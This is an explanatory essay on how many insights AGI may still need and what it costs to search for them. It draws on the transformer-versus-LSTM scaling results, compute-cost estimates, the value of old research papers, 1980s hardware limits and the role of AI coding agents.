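Suppose AGI needs five more insights, and researchers have 1,000 plausible candidates for each. If each correct insight improves the program's score by itself, they can find all five in at most 5,000 tests. If the score doesn't improve until all five are in place, they may have to test as many as 1,000⁵ combinations, or a million billion. Carmack bets that fewer than six insights are missing, but his timetable depends at least as much on whether each one helps by itself as on how many there are.

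Training a language model gives good feedback on partial progress, because the loss falls a little with each small improvement. Carmack's proposed test with eight Atari games could do the same for lifelong learning, since a program that forgets slightly less would score slightly higher. However, one run takes about 44 hours at normal game speed, so 1,000 runs on a single machine would take about five years.

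Known building blocks also shrink the search. At 80 bits a line, there are 2^320 possible four-line programs. If each line must apply one of 100 familiar operations, only 100 million remain. Chollet's growing library of blocks, which The Decoder describes, would shrink it in the same way.

### A three-line idea

Attention, the mechanism that lets a language model use information from earlier tokens, is a good example of a short idea. For each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Then it needs only three lines, in which `@` multiplies tables of numbers:

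```
scores = q @ k.T / sqrt(d)
shares = softmax(scores)
output = shares @ v
```

The first line computes a score for every token so far. It multiplies the current token's query by that token's key, number by number, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the key's length, d. The second line turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The third adds up the tokens' values, weighted by those shares.

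Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet", and the query for "cabinet" scores 2 against "keys" and 0 against each of the other four words. The share for "keys" is e² times the share for each other word, so "keys" gets 65% and the others get about 9% each. The output is mostly the value for "keys", which can help the network predict "are" rather than "is".

Mathematicians knew every operation in these lines long before anyone built a neural network. But the LSTM, the leading network for text before attention-based networks replaced it, dates from 1997, and researchers didn't add attention to translation networks until 2014. Those networks still read a sentence one token at a time and carried what they had read in a fixed-size memory. In 2017 a team at Google removed this recurrence and kept the attention, which produced the transformer. Their larger model trained for three and a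 half days on eight GPUs.

### When a good idea becomes visible

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this change by training LSTMs and transformers of various sizes and comparing how much computing each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as a modern transformer at the smallest scale, and 29 times as much at a lower loss, which takes more training to reach.

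Extending these trends, they estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of computing used in 2017. At the 2023 scale, about 10²² operations, it was 352-fold, even for an early transformer without later improvements. By their figures, the computing used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year and the transformer's advantage grew 63% a year, so each tenfold increase in computing roughly doubles the advantage.

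The larger numbers are uncertain because the biggest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, less than a thousandth as many as Olmo 3, and small errors in the trend for LSTMs would change the results a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of published models, found that improvements of this kind, which grow with scale, were negligible. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is better on this point because they could vary one thing at a time, while published models differ in many ways at once.

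They also describe a discovery that needed no new code. Developers with a fixed computing budget have to choose between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the model and the text should grow equally. The two rules give similar results at the small scales the OpenAI team tested but diverge at larger ones. By 2023, according to Gundlach and colleagues, switching to the newer rule was worth a factor of 3.7. A developer could switch by changing a number or two, but finding the right numbers required training many models.

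A researcher could also easily reject a method that works after trying it only with poor settings. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer trained using SGD on batches of more than 128 examples. SGD is a simpler rule for adjusting weights than Adam, the rule in microgpt. But others have found settings with which SGD does almost as well as Adam.

### The price of a test

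The computing for Olmo 3's main training run of 10²⁴ operations cost about $2.75 million. At that rate, a test with 10¹⁶ operations, near the bottom of Gundlach and colleagues' range, costs about three cents, while a test with 10²² operations costs $27,500. Testing 1,000 ideas would therefore cost about $30 at the small scale and $27.5 million at the large one. All of the $20 million that Carmack raised would pay for about 700 of the larger tests.

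These prices show why nobody finds an idea like attention by trying every combination of operations. Attention's three lines of code apply four basic operations: two multiplications of tables, a division and the conversion to shares. Testing all 100 million four-step sequences from a list of 100 operations would cost $2.75 million at about three cents each, and $2.75 trillion at the larger scale. A researcher can reject most of the sequences as nonsense without testing them, but only by understanding neural networks. The line count doesn't measure that understanding, which is a large part of what makes discovery possible.

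A method that uses less computing is to train models with each idea at several small sizes and see whether the idea's advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues did this and found that the transformer's lead was already clearly growing in models with fewer than 30 million weights. But OpenAI's 2020 rule was also based partly on small models, and it misled developers about large ones.

### Old papers

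Carmack suggests that much of the discovery may already be done. On the podcast, Fridman read out a bet Carmack had written down, that "clear antecedents of all the critical remaining steps" for AGI are already somewhere in today's literature. Carmack said this was likely, since researchers had tried some old ideas only "with 12 neurons". He also complained of a herd mentality in the big labs, which compete on the same few approaches. According to Summify, Chollet also recommends neglected research from the 1970s and 1980s. He suggests genetic algorithms too, which repeatedly vary a population of candidate solutions and keep the best.

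Gundlach and colleagues' results make Carmack's view more plausible. If the transformer's advantage grows with scale, other ideas that looked useless in tiny networks may also be valuable in large ones. They also raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. A researcher testing such an algorithm on small models in 1990 would have had good reason to abandon it.

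An old idea that failed a small test would fail it again today, so somebody has to choose which old ideas to test at larger scale. The literature gives little guidance. If 100,000 papers are worth considering, a person reading ten a day would need about 27 years to read them all. An idea's age isn't a good guide either, since the LSTM was a celebrated old idea and still fell further behind as computers improved.

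Most published ideas also help little. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements that developers had widely adopted, yet most saved less than a third of the computing. The gains also overlapped, so using all the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a total gain of only 7.9 times, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

Carmack's bet is hard to lose because, once an idea has succeeded, people can usually find an older paper that came close to it. People don't keep a list of old ideas that were revived without success, so we can't tell how often searching old papers for ideas succeeds. An older paper that only vaguely anticipates an idea may also leave most of the work undone. Translation researchers had published the attention mechanism by 2014, but it took another three years for anyone to show that a network could work without reading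 one token at a time.

### Could a computer of the 1980s have run it?

If an AGI is only a short program, perhaps someone who knew what to write could have run it decades ago. Summify's account of Chollet's interview doesn't attribute this claim to him, though it would fit his view that today's methods are far from the best possible. Carmack's estimate doesn't imply this claim, because he expects the missing insights to need thousands of GPUs.

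The table assumes a late-1980s supercomputer that does a billion operations a second. It includes a chatbot from *We’ve Found the Only Good AI Chatbot* (Landymore, 2026). The chatbot has 367,000 weights, fits on a floppy disk and runs on MS-DOS, the operating system of most personal computers in the 1980s. The number of tokens used to train it is unknown, so the table assumes 100 million.

| Task | Operations | Time at a billion a second |
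|---|---|---|
| Training microgpt | About 180 million | 0.2 seconds |
| Solving one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle with AlexNot | 300 billion, if a modern processor does ten billion a second | 5 minutes |
| Training the floppy-disk chatbot | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.5 days |
| Training the $100 nanochat model | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1,270 years |
| Training Olmo 3 32B | 10²⁴ | 32 million years |

So a laboratory in 1988 could have trained a small transformer if it had thought of one, but it wouldn't have learned much from the result. The floppy-disk chatbot correctly classifies whales as mammals, but it gives 17 times 23 as 96 and names the king of France as "Antarce Newton". Someone who saw those answers in 1988 would have had no obvious reason to think that a much larger version could write software.

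To train a model like Olmo 3 in one year, the laboratory would have needed a method 32 million times as efficient as today's. By the higher estimates, methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of that gain wouldn't have helped in the 1980s, because it appears only with large amounts of computing. Gundlach and colleagues think that all the progress from 2012 to 2023 may amount to a factor of 20 at 10¹⁶ operations, which would take the imagined supercomputer about four months.

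An AGI for a 1980s computer would therefore need a very different kind of learner, one that did well with little computing. Chollet hopes symbolic descent will produce one, but Ndea has yet to demonstrate this. AlexNot is some evidence in his favour, because it solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and could have run on a 1980s supercomputer. Case and Danger, who wrote it, had the advantage of decades of research in cognitive science, and they also credit Anthropic's Claude models with help on the code and research.

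People often cite the brain as proof that much better learners are possible. geohot (2026), in *AI is Now Smarter than Me*, writes that the small amount of data the brain receives shows how much room there is for improvement. That is a fair argument about data, but the brain does a great deal of computing with the data it gets. If each of its 100 trillion connections does one operation a second, a year of brain activity takes 3 × 10²¹ operations, or 100,000 years on the imagined supercomputer. Carmack thinks a computer could work with far fewer connections than the brain has. It would need to work with about one connection for every 100,000 in the brain to fit that year of activity into a year of the supercomputer's time.

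### What coding agents change

AI systems can now write much of the code. geohot, who has spent years on tinygrad, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra often writes better small blocks of code than he would. When he gave several models the first week's assignment from a university course, only Astra passed every hidden test, and its code was a third as long as the other models'. He also had Claude Fable 5.2 direct several other Claude models in building a server, which ran faster than anything he could have built in a similar time.

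With coding agents, an AGI program would no longer have to be short for one person to write it. Nvidia's agents wrote the 63,543-line core of VibeTensor in about two months, so one person with agents could probably produce a program longer than Carmack's estimate.

Agents can also do some of the searching. geohot had always imagined that tinygrad would one day have a powerful search for better GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out individual calculations on a graphics chip. He now thinks this search "was just an LLM", since Google's Gemini Neon writes better kernels than he can. This is one engineer's experience, and kernels are unusually easy to search for because a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right answer and time it in a fraction of a second. A new learning algorithm may need days of training before anyone can tell whether it works well.

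Agents could also read all 100,000 old papers, which would help with Carmack's complaint that nobody can keep up with the literature. But if they picked 10,000 promising ideas, testing them would cost about $275 at the small scale and $275 million at the large one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple formula to show how far computing could hold back automated research. Economists often assume that an AI's capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing used for training. If better algorithms help only at large scale, an extreme version would be

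C = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose A is 100 and T is 10. The usual formula gives a capability of 1,000, but this one gives 10 × 10, or 100. If agents then improve the algorithms tenfold, the capability stays at 100, while doubling the computing raises it to 400.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests a more hopeful reading of Gundlach and colleagues' results. Developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they expected more computing power every year and had little reason to look for others. If so, a programmer with a few GPUs and a team of agents could look for ideas that help small models, at three cents a test. No one knows how many such ideas exist. University researchers have had to work with small models for years, and the changes widely adopted in that time rarely made a small model even twice as efficient.
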